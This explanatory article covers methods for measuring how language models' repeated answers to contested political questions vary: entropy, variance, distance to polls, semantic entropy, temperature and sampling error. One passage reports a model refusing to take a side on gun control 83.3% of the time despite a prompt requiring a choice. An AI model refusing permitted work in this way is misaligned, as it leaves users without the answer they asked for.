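# Using entropy and repeated sampling to test whether language models reflect ambiguity in contested political opinions

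## Contested questions and what a sampled answer is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It chooses each piece partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers who study how these models handle politics ask a model the same question many times, sort the answers by stance (for, against or neutral), and treat the resulting shares as the model's answer distribution. Entropy summarizes these shares in a single number, which is zero when every answer takes the same stance and rises as the answers spread out more evenly. The researchers usually want to learn whether the model registers that a question is contested, meaning that informed people hold opposed views and no agreed method settles the matter.

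Whether to keep the death penalty is a contested question. If a researcher asks a model about it 20 times, all 20 answers may favour abolition, or 13 may favour keeping the penalty and 7 abolishing it. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, ran a larger version of this exercise on models released in 2024 and 2025. They took 107 debates from an Encyclopaedia Britannica website, prepared six neutral wordings of each question, and asked each wording 15 times, for 90 answers per model and debate.

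Even with 90 answers, the share favouring one side can be hard to interpret. If 15 of the 90 favoured keeping the death penalty, the model might have given that answer every time under one of the six wordings and never under the other five, or its answers might have varied at random under every wording.

The results varied a good deal from debate to debate. Answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. In 222 of 575 model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4 often took no side. On gun control, it refused 83.3% of the time, although the prompt explicitly asked for a choice.

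### Where the variation comes from

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with the new token added to the text. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random by flattening or sharpening the probabilities.

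If a multiple-choice question is answered with a single letter, a researcher can read the token probabilities directly instead of sampling. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this with opinion poll questions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* In one example, they told an OpenAI model to answer as a Democrat and asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Of the four options, "a great deal" received about 55% of the probability and "a fair amount" about 45%, while the other two received almost none. Twenty draws from that distribution would give roughly eleven answers of "a great deal" and nine of "a fair amount".

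Stance is harder to measure in free text, because no single token expresses the stance of a three-paragraph answer and an early phrase such as "opponents point out" can slant the rest. Researchers therefore sample whole answers and classify each one. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. If 66% of a model's answers favour keeping the death penalty over the long run, most batches of 20 will contain anywhere from 9 to 17 such answers.

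How widely the answers vary also depends on training. Companies first train a model to predict a very large body of text. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that this stage rewards a model for producing each answer about as often as the writers of the text did, so if the public is divided, the model's answers should be too. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, does not reward this match, and they suggest that it narrows the spread of answers. This fits the earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that the same OpenAI model, which had been through post-training, put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions. The gun example was therefore unusual.

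A more recent study, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), examined how retraining a model on one subject affects its answers on another. Before retraining, the model put over 95% of its probability on one value of a numerical scale for eight of nine political questions. It tended to begin its justifications by saying that an AI has no personal opinions. A 20–0 result on the death penalty may therefore be due more to post-training in general than to anything about the death penalty.

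### Four things called ambiguity

Researchers say that a model "reflects ambiguity" when its answers vary on a statement such as "The state should keep the death penalty for the worst murders." But "ambiguity" can refer to several different conditions.

The wording is unclear because "worst" might refer to the number of victims, their age or the cruelty of the killer, and "keep" might mean leaving the law on the books or carrying out executions. Two people who agree on every point of policy could therefore read the sentence differently and give different answers. The alternative offered also matters. The polling company Gallup's *Death Penalty* (2006), a running record of its surveys, includes a question on whether people favour the penalty for murder and another that makes them choose between it and life imprisonment without parole. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's page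 *Public Opinion*, asking only whether people favour the penalty does not measure their opinion of it as practised, which also depends on the risks of mistakes and bias and on the cost.

Better wording can remove much of this kind of disagreement. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, asked nine people at a time whether one sentence followed from another. Their agreement on ambiguous sentences was 0.12, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.67 after linguists rewrote the sentences so that each had one reading.

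Rewording a contested question will not remove the division among people. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 66% of US adults favoured the death penalty and 32% opposed it. Republicans favoured it by 84% to 15%, while Democrats split 51% to 48%. Most respondents presumably understood the question in much the same way, but they disagreed about the answer.

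The same survey shows signs of ambivalence, which is a conflict within one person. Some 73% of respondents saw a risk of executing an innocent person, and 66% favoured the death penalty, so at least 39% of adults must have held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least a quarter favoured it while thinking that it does not deter serious crime. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) bases a theory of polling on such conflicts. Wikisum's *A simple theory of the survey response* quotes its axiom that "most people possess opposing considerations on most issues". In this theory, a respondent answers from whichever considerations come to mind at that moment.

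On this theory, a person's answer is something like a random draw. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?*, Jenke and King measure how often a respondent answers the same yes-or-no question differently on two occasions. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, a trade-press report on their work, roughly a quarter of respondents do so, even when the questions are well designed.

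Finally, the question may have no correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees. These definitions mix evidence with popularity, but people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. Pew's respondents also divided 59% to 39% over whether executions deter murder, which is a question of fact, though a hard one to study. More data on crime would not settle whether the state may kill a murderer who poses no further danger, because that is a moral question.

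A single ambiguity score can hide the difference between people disagreeing with each other and each person being unsure. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use the term "ambiguity" inconsistently, and they propose a score for how ambiguous a written rule is. Raters judge whether the rule permits a given case, and the score rises with the chance that two independent verdicts conflict. It reaches its maximum both when half the raters are certain of "yes" and half are certain of "no", and when every rater is exactly torn between the two. Dong and colleagues can distinguish these cases because they know which rater gave which judgment. Twenty answers from one model have no such labels, so a 13–7 split might resemble 20 people who disagree or one person who keeps wavering.

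### Spread across answers and balance within one

Counting stances also leaves out what each answer contains. Ten answers may each weigh both sides of the death penalty debate and decline to choose, while another ten may consist of five flat endorsements and five flat rejections. Both sets average out to the middle, although only the second varies in stance from answer to answer. A user who asks once would get a balanced answer from the first set but a one-sided answer from the second.

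The design of *Persona Perspectives* (2026) can detect the difference. The study collected ten free-text answers from the model Llama 3.1 8B to each of several hundred controversial statements, and had a second model grade each answer as endorsing, ambivalent or denying. It also asked for a plain yes or no. This second format is a forced choice, meaning the model has to pick one of the listed options and can't give an ambivalent answer.

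The same model can be balanced in one role and one-sided in another. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) had models write answers to disputed questions and also judge them. The models wrote balanced and varied answers but took definite sides as judges, including on citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants. Reading only the written answers would not have shown that the models took sides.

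### Three targets for a test

To judge how well a model handles a contested question, a researcher needs some idea of what a good set of answers would look like. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, frames this choice as two questions: how a model should respond to human disagreement, and whose judgments define success. Tests of repeated answers can have three different aims, and the same 20 answers may meet one aim and fail the others. The table applies these aims to four invented sets of answers about the death penalty.

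| Twenty answers | Match a public split 66–32 | Acknowledge disagreement in each answer | Hold a position with suitable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 flatly for keeping it, 7 flatly against | Yes | No | No |
| 20 that present both sides and choose neither | No | Yes | No |
| 20 that favour abolition with moderate confidence, without giving the other side | No | No | Yes |
| 20 flatly for abolition | No | No | No |

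The case for matching the public's distribution of opinions is clearest when the model stands in for a population, for example when a researcher tries out a survey before paying for real respondents. Sorensen and colleagues call this kind of matching distributional pluralism. A model that gives each opinion in proportion to its public support also includes minority views, which a model that always gives the majority answer would leave out. But somebody has to choose which public the model should match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that existing inequalities shape opinion distributions, so copying them may copy the exclusions as well, and that opinions shift over time.

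Polls of the same population can also give different figures. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reports that 49% of US adults favoured the penalty in Gallup's latest poll, and Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, gives the share opposed as 45%. Gallup's figure for support is 17 points below Pew's from a few months earlier. Some of the gap probably comes from method, since Pew's telephone polls in 2019 and 2020 found support 9 to 13 points lower than its online surveys did at about the same time. A model with a 13–7 split in favour looks representative when compared with Pew's poll, but too favourable to the death penalty when compared with Gallup's.

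Acknowledging disagreement within each answer helps a person who asks only once and never sees the other 19 answers. Sorensen and colleagues call the full version of this, in which a response covers every reasonable view, Overton pluralism. They warn that it may conflict with matching public opinion, and that defining the range of "reasonable" views badly produces false balance.

There is good evidence that people accept answers that present both sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated responses on 20 divisive issues. A response with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 out of 1 with people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with people on the more liberal side. One-sided responses scored around 0.75 with the side they favoured and below 0.5 with the other. The loss of approval from presenting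 both sides was uneven, though. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower than for a response that took their side. Approval also doesn't measure accuracy or completeness, since a reader may approve of a response that leaves out the best argument.

Some participants in Stray and colleagues' study wanted the model to take a position. One praised a response for stating its answer immediately, and another, shown a balanced response on school vouchers, objected that there were not two sides to consider. A model that states a view and how sure it is gives the user something to argue with, and it need not treat a weak argument as equal to a strong one. But it is hard to say what level of confidence is suitable. People can check a weather forecaster's 70% against how often it rained, but they have no comparable check for a 70% judgment that the death penalty is wrong, and it is not obvious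 what that number would mean. In practice, whoever trained the model also chooses which side it takes.

### Why a fixed side matters

One model advises a great many people. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with language models changed political attitudes, in one case without any intent to persuade. If a hundred people each ask a different friend about the death penalty, the friends will disagree and their influence will partly cancel out. A model that favors abolition in all 20 of its sampled answers would influence all hundred people in the same direction.

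Consulting a second model may not help much. Triedman and Shmatikov ran five models on all 107 issues, and on 21 of those issues each model favored one side in nearly all its answers. In most of these cases, a user who switched models would hear the same view again. On one of the 21, all five models agreed in every answer that AI is beneficial for society.

A model whose sampled answers split 13–7 would push users in both directions, so its overall effect on opinion would probably be smaller than that of a model that always takes the same side. But each user would still get a side at random, with no sign that the next user might get the opposite one. If the evidence settles a question, however, users are better off all hearing the same answer, so the objection to a model that always takes one side is only as strong as the case that the question is contested.

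## How entropy, spread and confidence are computed

Researchers sample N answers to the same prompt, code each one for stance and compute a measure from the share of answers in each category. Suppose a model answers "Should the state keep the death penalty for murder?" 20 times, and 12 answers are for, 6 against and 2 neutral. The shares are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues set out this procedure for moral dilemmas with two possible actions in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). They sampled answers from 28 models and used a set of rules to match each answer to one of the actions. A second model can also do the matching. Each answer should come from a new conversation, because earlier answers left in the prompt could influence later ones.

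The prompt affects which stances can appear. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used a prompt that required a clear stance in at most 50 words and ruled out neutrality. With such a prompt, entropy measures how consistently a model picks a side when it has to pick one. The sampling date can also affect the answers. In *Knowing Your Uncertainty* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a company's updates to its models changed the answers to the same task.

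### Entropy and agreement

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, is the average surprise of an answer. An answer with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so rare answers are more surprising than common ones. Entropy weights each stance's surprise by its share and adds the results:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

In the example, the surprise is 0.74 bits for an answer in favour, 1.74 for one against and 3.32 for a neutral one. The entropy is their weighted sum, 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit between two stances and 1.585 bits among three. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

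Normalised entropy is H divided by its maximum, log₂ K, where K is the number of options. It runs from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to compare questions with different numbers of options. The example has a normalised entropy of 1.295 / 1.585 = 0.82.

Normalising can also mislead. If the researcher discards the two neutral answers, the entropy falls to 0.918 bits for the remaining 12–6 split. But the maximum also falls, to 1 bit, so the normalised entropy rises from 0.82 to 0.92 even though the model's answers have not changed. A study that reports normalised entropy therefore needs to state how it treated neutral answers and refusals.

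Within-model agreement is the share of answers that take the most common stance, which is 60% in the example. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, prefer entropy to measures based on the leading answer because entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are split among the other stances. The table compares several sets of 20 answers. Its last column gives the variance, a measure of spread, with "for" scored as 1, neutral as 0 and "against" as −1.

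| For / against / neutral | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Agreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 6 / 2 | 1.295 | 0.82 | 60% | 0.81 |
| 6 / 12 / 2 | 1.295 | 0.82 | 60% | 0.81 |
| 12 / 8 / 0 | 0.971 | 0.61 | 60% | 0.96 |
| 10 / 10 / 0 | 1.000 | 0.63 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Swapping the two sides doesn't change any of these measures, so they can't show which side a model favours. Twenty neutral answers also score the same as 20 endorsements. A model that divides evenly between the two sides has lower entropy than one with a 12–6–2 split, because neutral answers count as a third option. Variance gives the opposite order, which someone who thinks of a contested question as having two opposed camps might expect.

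### Spread on an ordered scale

Many surveys offer an ordered scale, such as one from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". Entropy treats the points as unrelated labels. A model that answers −2 half the time and 2 the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. So does a model that answers −1 half the time and 1 the other half, although it never takes a strong position.

Variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, distinguishes the two cases. Both models have a mean of 0, but the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The calculation assumes that the points on the scale are equally far apart, so moving from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" counts as much as moving from "neutral" to "disagree". It also requires each answer to have a numerical value. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language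 Models*, chooses entropy for free text because there is no obvious way to define the mean of several sentences.

Coding responses only as for or against can hide changes in how strongly a model agrees or disagrees. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with four possible responses. Without special instructions, the most probable response from Google's largest Gemma model was at either end of the scale for about 60% of the statements. Instructing it to answer as a centrist reduced this to between 21% and 26%. The side the model took changed much less, so counting only responses for and against would have missed most of the effect.

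### Comparison with human opinion

To compare a model with the public, researchers need a measure that depends on which stance each share belongs to. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between the model's shares, p, and the public's shares, q, and halves the result:

D = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Suppose a poll finds that 30% of people are for the death penalty, 60% are against it and 10% are neutral. The model's shares differ from the public's by 0.30, 0.30 and 0, so the distance is 0.30. This means 30% of the model's answers would have to change stance to match the public.

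Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, proposed using this distance for tasks where human judges disagree. They also proposed the entropy gap, the model's entropy minus the human entropy. In the example, the gap is zero because the public's shares are the model's shares in a different order. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, found a few real cases like this when they compared a model with people who had labelled texts as offensive or abusive. They warn that comparing a model with people by entropy alone can be misleading.

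The two measures can rank two publics in opposite orders. Pew found a 66–32 split in favour of the death penalty. If the remaining 2% count as neutral, the model with the 12–6–2 split is at a distance of only 0.08 from Pew's respondents, but its entropy is 0.26 bits higher, mainly because it gives more neutral answers. By the entropy gap, the model is therefore closer to the invented public, which mostly disagrees with it, than to Pew's respondents, who mostly agree with it.

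A third option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratio of the shares. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (2024) describes it as sensitive to small changes and total variation distance as robust to them. The difference matters with small samples. If 2% of people are neutral and none of a model's 20 answers are, the divergence of the model from the public is infinite, but the missing share adds only 0.01 to the total variation distance.

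Chance alone also produces some distance. If a model's long-run shares matched Pew's exactly, batches of 20 answers would still differ from Pew's shares by an average distance of about 0.10. A measured distance of 0.08 is therefore no evidence of a mismatch, but 0.30 would be.

### Semantic entropy

When answers are free text, the researcher has to decide which ones count as the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to account for the many ways a model can express one answer. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counting these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. Combining the two that mean the same thing gives 0.33 nats.

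To compute semantic entropy, a researcher samples several answers to one prompt. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups a pair together if each answer entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. The researcher then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also used a discrete version, which uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead of their summed probabilities and so doesn't need token probabilities. They sampled ten answers to each question.

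Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect made-up facts. Grouping answers by entailment suits that purpose fairly well, but it can divide answers too finely. They asked a model when a television service was launched, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The method put these in separate groups and scored the model as uncertain, although the answers were compatible.

This problem is much worse for opinions, because people can reach the same position for different reasons. One answer may be against the death penalty because courts sometimes convict innocent people, and another because the state has no right to kill. Neither answer entails the other, so if a model gives each one ten times, grouping by entailment yields 1 bit of entropy, even though all twenty answers are against the death penalty.

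In the running example, suppose that 7 of the 12 answers in favour appeal to deterrence and 5 to retribution, while the 6 answers against divide evenly between two reasons. Entropy is 1.295 bits when answers are grouped by stance alone and 2.18 bits when they are grouped by stance and reason. The additional 0.89 bits come entirely from the variety of arguments, so they do not show any further variation in the model's stance.

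Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem with biographies. When they asked a model to write the same sentence again, it might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, so they broke the text into separate claims and asked a question about each one. For a political opinion, the equivalent is to group the answers by stance.

Liu formally justifies choosing such a rule. Users can define sameness to suit their needs as long as every answer matches itself, matching works in both directions, and two answers that match a third also match each other. "Takes the same stance" meets these conditions if each answer has exactly one stance. Researchers still have to decide how to code an answer that supports the death penalty only for terrorists, and coding it as "for" will give a different entropy from coding it as "neutral".

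Coding errors add entropy when a model is consistent. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that their automatic comparisons were correct 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. If a model favoured the death penalty in all 20 of its answers, a stance coder that is right 95% of the time would mislabel one of them on average. The resulting 19–1 split has an entropy of 0.29 bits. A small positive entropy may therefore come from the coder's errors.

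### Sampled shares, token probabilities and stated confidence

Sampled shares work with any model and any form of answer, including long free text. Their main drawbacks are sampling error and the expense of repeated queries. Token probabilities avoid sampling error, but companies do not always make them available, and they are of little direct use for free text.

Debevc and colleagues used token probabilities, rescaling the model's raw scores for the four permitted answers to each statement into probabilities that sum to 1. This excludes anything else the model might have written. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of answering "A" for keeping the death penalty, a 2% chance of answering "B" for abolishing it, and a 90% chance of starting a refusal. Rescaling turns this into an 80–20 split in favour of keeping the death penalty, although in ordinary use the model would nearly always refuse.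 Sampling would reveal the refusals unless the researcher discarded them too. Pavlovic and Poesio, for instance, left invalid responses out of their totals.

Stated confidence comes from asking the model how sure it is. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) first asked the model for an answer, then for the probability that the answer was correct. They used this method to label texts for politeness, political bias and stance on global warming. In all three, answers with higher stated confidence agreed with human labels more often. But the model was judging what other people's texts expressed, which human readers could check in a way they can't check a moral judgment about the death penalty.

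Evidence on stated confidence is mixed even for questions with correct answers. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, cite some studies that found it well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, and others that found models overconfident. They also tested the assumption that lets researchers use sampled answers as a sign of confidence, that answers similar to a model's other answers are more likely to be correct. They found support for it in question answering, summarization and writing database queries. Researchers can mark answers in these tasks as right or wrong, so the result may not extend to contested questions.

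Stated confidence can also conflict with the share of sampled answers that take each stance. A model might favour the death penalty in 12 answers and oppose it in 6, with a stated confidence of 90% every time. If these scores are read as probabilities that a stance is right, they contradict each other, because two opposing stances can't both be 90% likely to be right. Averaging the scores to 90% would hide the contradiction, so a researcher who collects stated confidence should report it separately for each stance.

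Researchers can also ask the model to estimate how opinions divide among people. Pavlovic and Poesio compared this method with sampling and token probabilities, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They took 101 texts from each of three collections that several people had labelled. The average distance from the human shares was 0.20 to 0.36 for the model's direct estimates and 0.07 to 0.26 for its sampled answers, depending on the collection and temperature. However, direct estimates test how well a model can predict other people's views, and newer models may do so more accurately. A good estimate would not show that the model's own answers vary in the same proportions.

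### The effect of temperature

When an answer is a single token, the effect of temperature is easy to calculate. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

pₖ(T) = pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model has a 70–30 split at this setting, then at temperature 0.5 the software squares both numbers, which gives 0.49 and 0.09, or about 85–15 after rescaling. At temperature 2, it takes their square roots and rescales them to about 60–40. The entropy is 0.62 bits at temperature 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.97 at 2. At temperature 0.1, the less likely answer would appear about twice in 10,000 draws.

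Two studies can therefore report very different entropies for the same model and question. Temperature also matters for models that nearly always give the same answer. At temperature 2, a 99–1 split becomes about 91–9, and its entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.44 bits. This increase follows arithmetically from the higher temperature, so it adds no information about how the model treats the question, even though the answers look more open.

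Pavlovic and Poesio's results are consistent with this. On the collection where people disagreed most, raising the temperature from nearly 0 to 2 reduced the distance between the sampled answers and the human shares from 0.26 to 0.22. On the collection where people agreed most, the distance increased from 0.08 to 0.10. Higher temperatures flatten every distribution, which can improve the match on divisive items but worsen it on items where most people agree.

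The formula does not apply directly to free text, where temperature acts on every token. A researcher has to sample again at each temperature to find how it affects stance.

Other settings can remove minority stances altogether. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Farquhar and colleagues set the total at 90%. With a single-letter answer and a 92–8 split, that setting would exclude the minority option however many answers the researcher drew. Pavlovic and Poesio set the total at 100%, which keeps every token.

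A model may not give the same answer every time at temperature 0, even though the software then always picks the most probable token. Liu describes an experiment in which six models, set up to be deterministic, ran eight tasks five times each. None produced identical text across runs on every task, apparently because of rounding in the hardware, though many of the differing outputs meant the same thing.

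### Sampling error

For a model that gave 12 of 20 answers in favour of the death penalty, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share in favour runs from about 39% to 78%, so the researcher can't be sure that the model favours it more often than not. Estimating a share near 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 answers.

If a model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, the long-run share of other answers could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, if 14% of its answers opposed the death penalty in the long run, about 5% of 20-answer batches would contain no opposing answer. With 90 identical answers, the upper limit falls to about 3%. These figures assume independent answers to the same prompt.

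Small samples also limit the values that entropy can take. Arana and colleagues point out that five draws allow only a few patterns. With three stances, these are 5–0–0, 4–1–0, 3–2–0, 3–1–1 and 2–2–1. Entropy jumps from 0 to 0.72 bits when one answer differs from the other four. Arana and colleagues found five draws enough to help identify wrong answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where any disagreement is a warning sign. Five draws are much less useful for telling a 70–30 split from a 90–10 split on a political question.

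Entropy from small samples is also too low on average. Flipping a fair coin twice shows why. The true entropy is 1 bit, but half the time both flips come out the same and the measured entropy is 0. The other half of the time it is 1 bit, so the average is only 0.5. A standard approximation puts the average shortfall at

(K − 1) / 2N nats

where K is the number of options that can occur. With three stances and 20 answers, this is 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, which would raise the example's entropy from 1.295 to about 1.37 bits. With five answers, the shortfall would be about 0.29 bits, though the approximation is less accurate for such small samples.

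*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) treats the error in estimated entropy as roughly constant when every method uses the same sample size, which keeps comparisons between methods fair. That is reasonable when the distributions have similar shapes. But small samples underestimate the entropy of a model whose answers vary, while they correctly measure zero entropy for a model that always gives the same answer. They therefore understate the difference between the two models.

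The error grows when there are many possible answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual estimate of semantic entropy from ten answers with a benchmark based on 100 answers and their token probabilities, and found that the estimate was too low on average. The paper then corrected for groups of answers that had not yet appeared, partly by using the number of groups that had appeared only once, since many such groups suggest that more remain to be found. The correction reduced the error for all 20 combinations of model and question set.

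Corrections of this kind help less with stances. When all 20 answers take the same stance, no stance appears exactly once, so the classic version of the estimate puts the probability of an unseen stance at zero, even though this is when a researcher would most like to know whether the model has a minority answer. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution, and that methods with less bias often vary more from sample to sample. Because there are only three stances to count, drawing more answers usually works better than correcting the estimate.

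### Variation within and between wordings

So far, all 20 answers have come from one prompt. If a researcher uses several wordings, the pooled answers mix variation under each wording with differences between wordings. Scherrer and colleagues provide a way to separate the two. They use six forms of each question, combining three templates with two orders of the options, and compute the entropy both for each form and for all the answers pooled. With the same number of answers for each wording:

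total entropy = average entropy within wordings + entropy due to wording

The last term is known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Scherrer and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a consistency score.

If a model always agrees under wording A and always disagrees under wording B, its pooled answers split evenly, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy within each wording is zero, so the whole bit is due to wording. The pooled answers alone can't distinguish this model from one that splits 50–50 under both wordings, which has the same total entropy, but all of it within wordings.

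This resolves the problem of the 90 answers to six wordings, in which 15 answers favour keeping the death penalty. The total entropy is 0.65 bits however those 15 are distributed among the wordings. All of it is due to wording if the 15 come from a single wording, and none of it is if every wording has the same proportion of answers in favour.

Most cases will be somewhere in between. Suppose the 12–6–2 result comes from two wordings with ten answers each. Wording A gives 9 for and 1 against, while wording B gives 3 for, 5 against and 2 neutral. Their entropies are 0.47 and 1.49 bits, which average 0.98. Subtracting this average from the total entropy of 1.295 bits leaves 0.32 bits due to wording, about a quarter of the total.

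Debevc and colleagues divide variance in the same way, using the law of total variance, which adds the average variance within prompts to the variance of the prompts' mean answers. With "for" scored as 1, neutral as 0 and "against" as −1, the example has a total variance of 0.81, of which 0.56 is within wordings and 0.25 is between them. The share due to wording is 31%, slightly more than with entropy, because variance reflects the distance between "for" and "against".

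Sampling error makes the entropy within wordings too low and the part due to wording too high. Each wording has fewer answers than the pooled set, so the entropy within wordings is underestimated by more than the total. With two wordings, three stances and ten answers per wording, a model that ignored the wording would still appear to have about 0.07 bits of entropy due to wording. A researcher should compare the measured value with this baseline before concluding that the model is sensitive to phrasing.

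The result also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. Scherrer and colleagues give each wording equal weight but acknowledge that nobody knows how often real users would choose each one. Adding an unusual wording can increase the total entropy without changing how the model answers ordinary questions. Even high entropy within every wording can have several causes, including a lack of knowledge.

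Lowering the temperature can shift variation from sampling to wording. For example, at temperature 1, a model might favour the death penalty 55% of the time under wording A and 45% under wording B. The total entropy is then 1 bit, and less than 0.01 bits of it is due to wording. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always favours the death penalty under A and always opposes it under B. The total is still 1 bit, but all of it is now due to wording.

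Debevc and colleagues observed this kind of shift in the four largest models they tested, most clearly in Alibaba's Qwen models. As the temperature fell, the variation within prompts decreased and sensitivity to the prompt increased, while the total stayed roughly the same. A researcher who used only one wording at temperature 0 would see none of this variation and might conclude that the model had settled on a side.

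## Why entropy cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance

If a model's answers split evenly under every wording, the split may reflect a real division of opinion or a gap in what the model has learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the usual names for these two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no further information would improve on predicting a 50% chance of heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model has failed to learn, so more data can reduce it.

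A model can make the same prediction whether a question is ambiguous or the model lacks information about it. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may predict heads with 50% probability because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Opinions raise the same problem. A model asked about an obscure planning dispute might split its answers evenly between two positions, giving an entropy of 1 bit, either because the residents are divided or because its training data contained almost nothing about the dispute.

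### When only one answer is right

Researchers often use high entropy as a warning that a model is wrong, as Farquhar and colleagues did to detect made-up facts. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show mathematically why this works when a question has one right answer, and why it stops working when there are several. They compare the model's answer distribution, p, with the true distribution of answers, p*, and divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

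total uncertainty = H(p*) + D(p* ‖ p)

D(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*ₖ log₂(p*ₖ / pₖ)

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the true one, is the epistemic part, or the model's error. It is zero only when the two distributions match.

If one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the error is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees some error. For example, if a model splits 70–30 between two answers, the right answer has a probability of at most 70%, so the error is at least 0.51 bits.

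Low entropy makes a small error likely but doesn't guarantee it. A model with a 99–1 split has an error of 0.01 bits if its preferred answer is right and 6.64 bits if it is wrong. A model with a low average error can't make many errors that large. Suppose the average is 0.5 bits and the model gives its preferred answer at least 99% probability on 80% of questions. Tomov and colleagues' result then implies that this answer is right on at least 90% of those questions. But a researcher needs an answer key to know the average error.

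### When several answers are right

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. If the model spreads its answers evenly over eight suitable animals, the entropy is 3 bits, even though every answer is correct. A researcher who treats entropy as a sign of error would trust this model less than one that always names the same wrong animal.

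Suppose the true distribution for a question is 50–50. A model that answers 50–50 has an entropy of 1 bit and no error. A model that answers 99–1 is more certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, but its error is 2.33 bits. The table shows how the two models' errors change with the true distribution.

| True distribution | Error of the 50–50 model (bits) | Error of the 99–1 model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
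| 50–50 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 100–0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0–100 | 1.00 | 6.64 |

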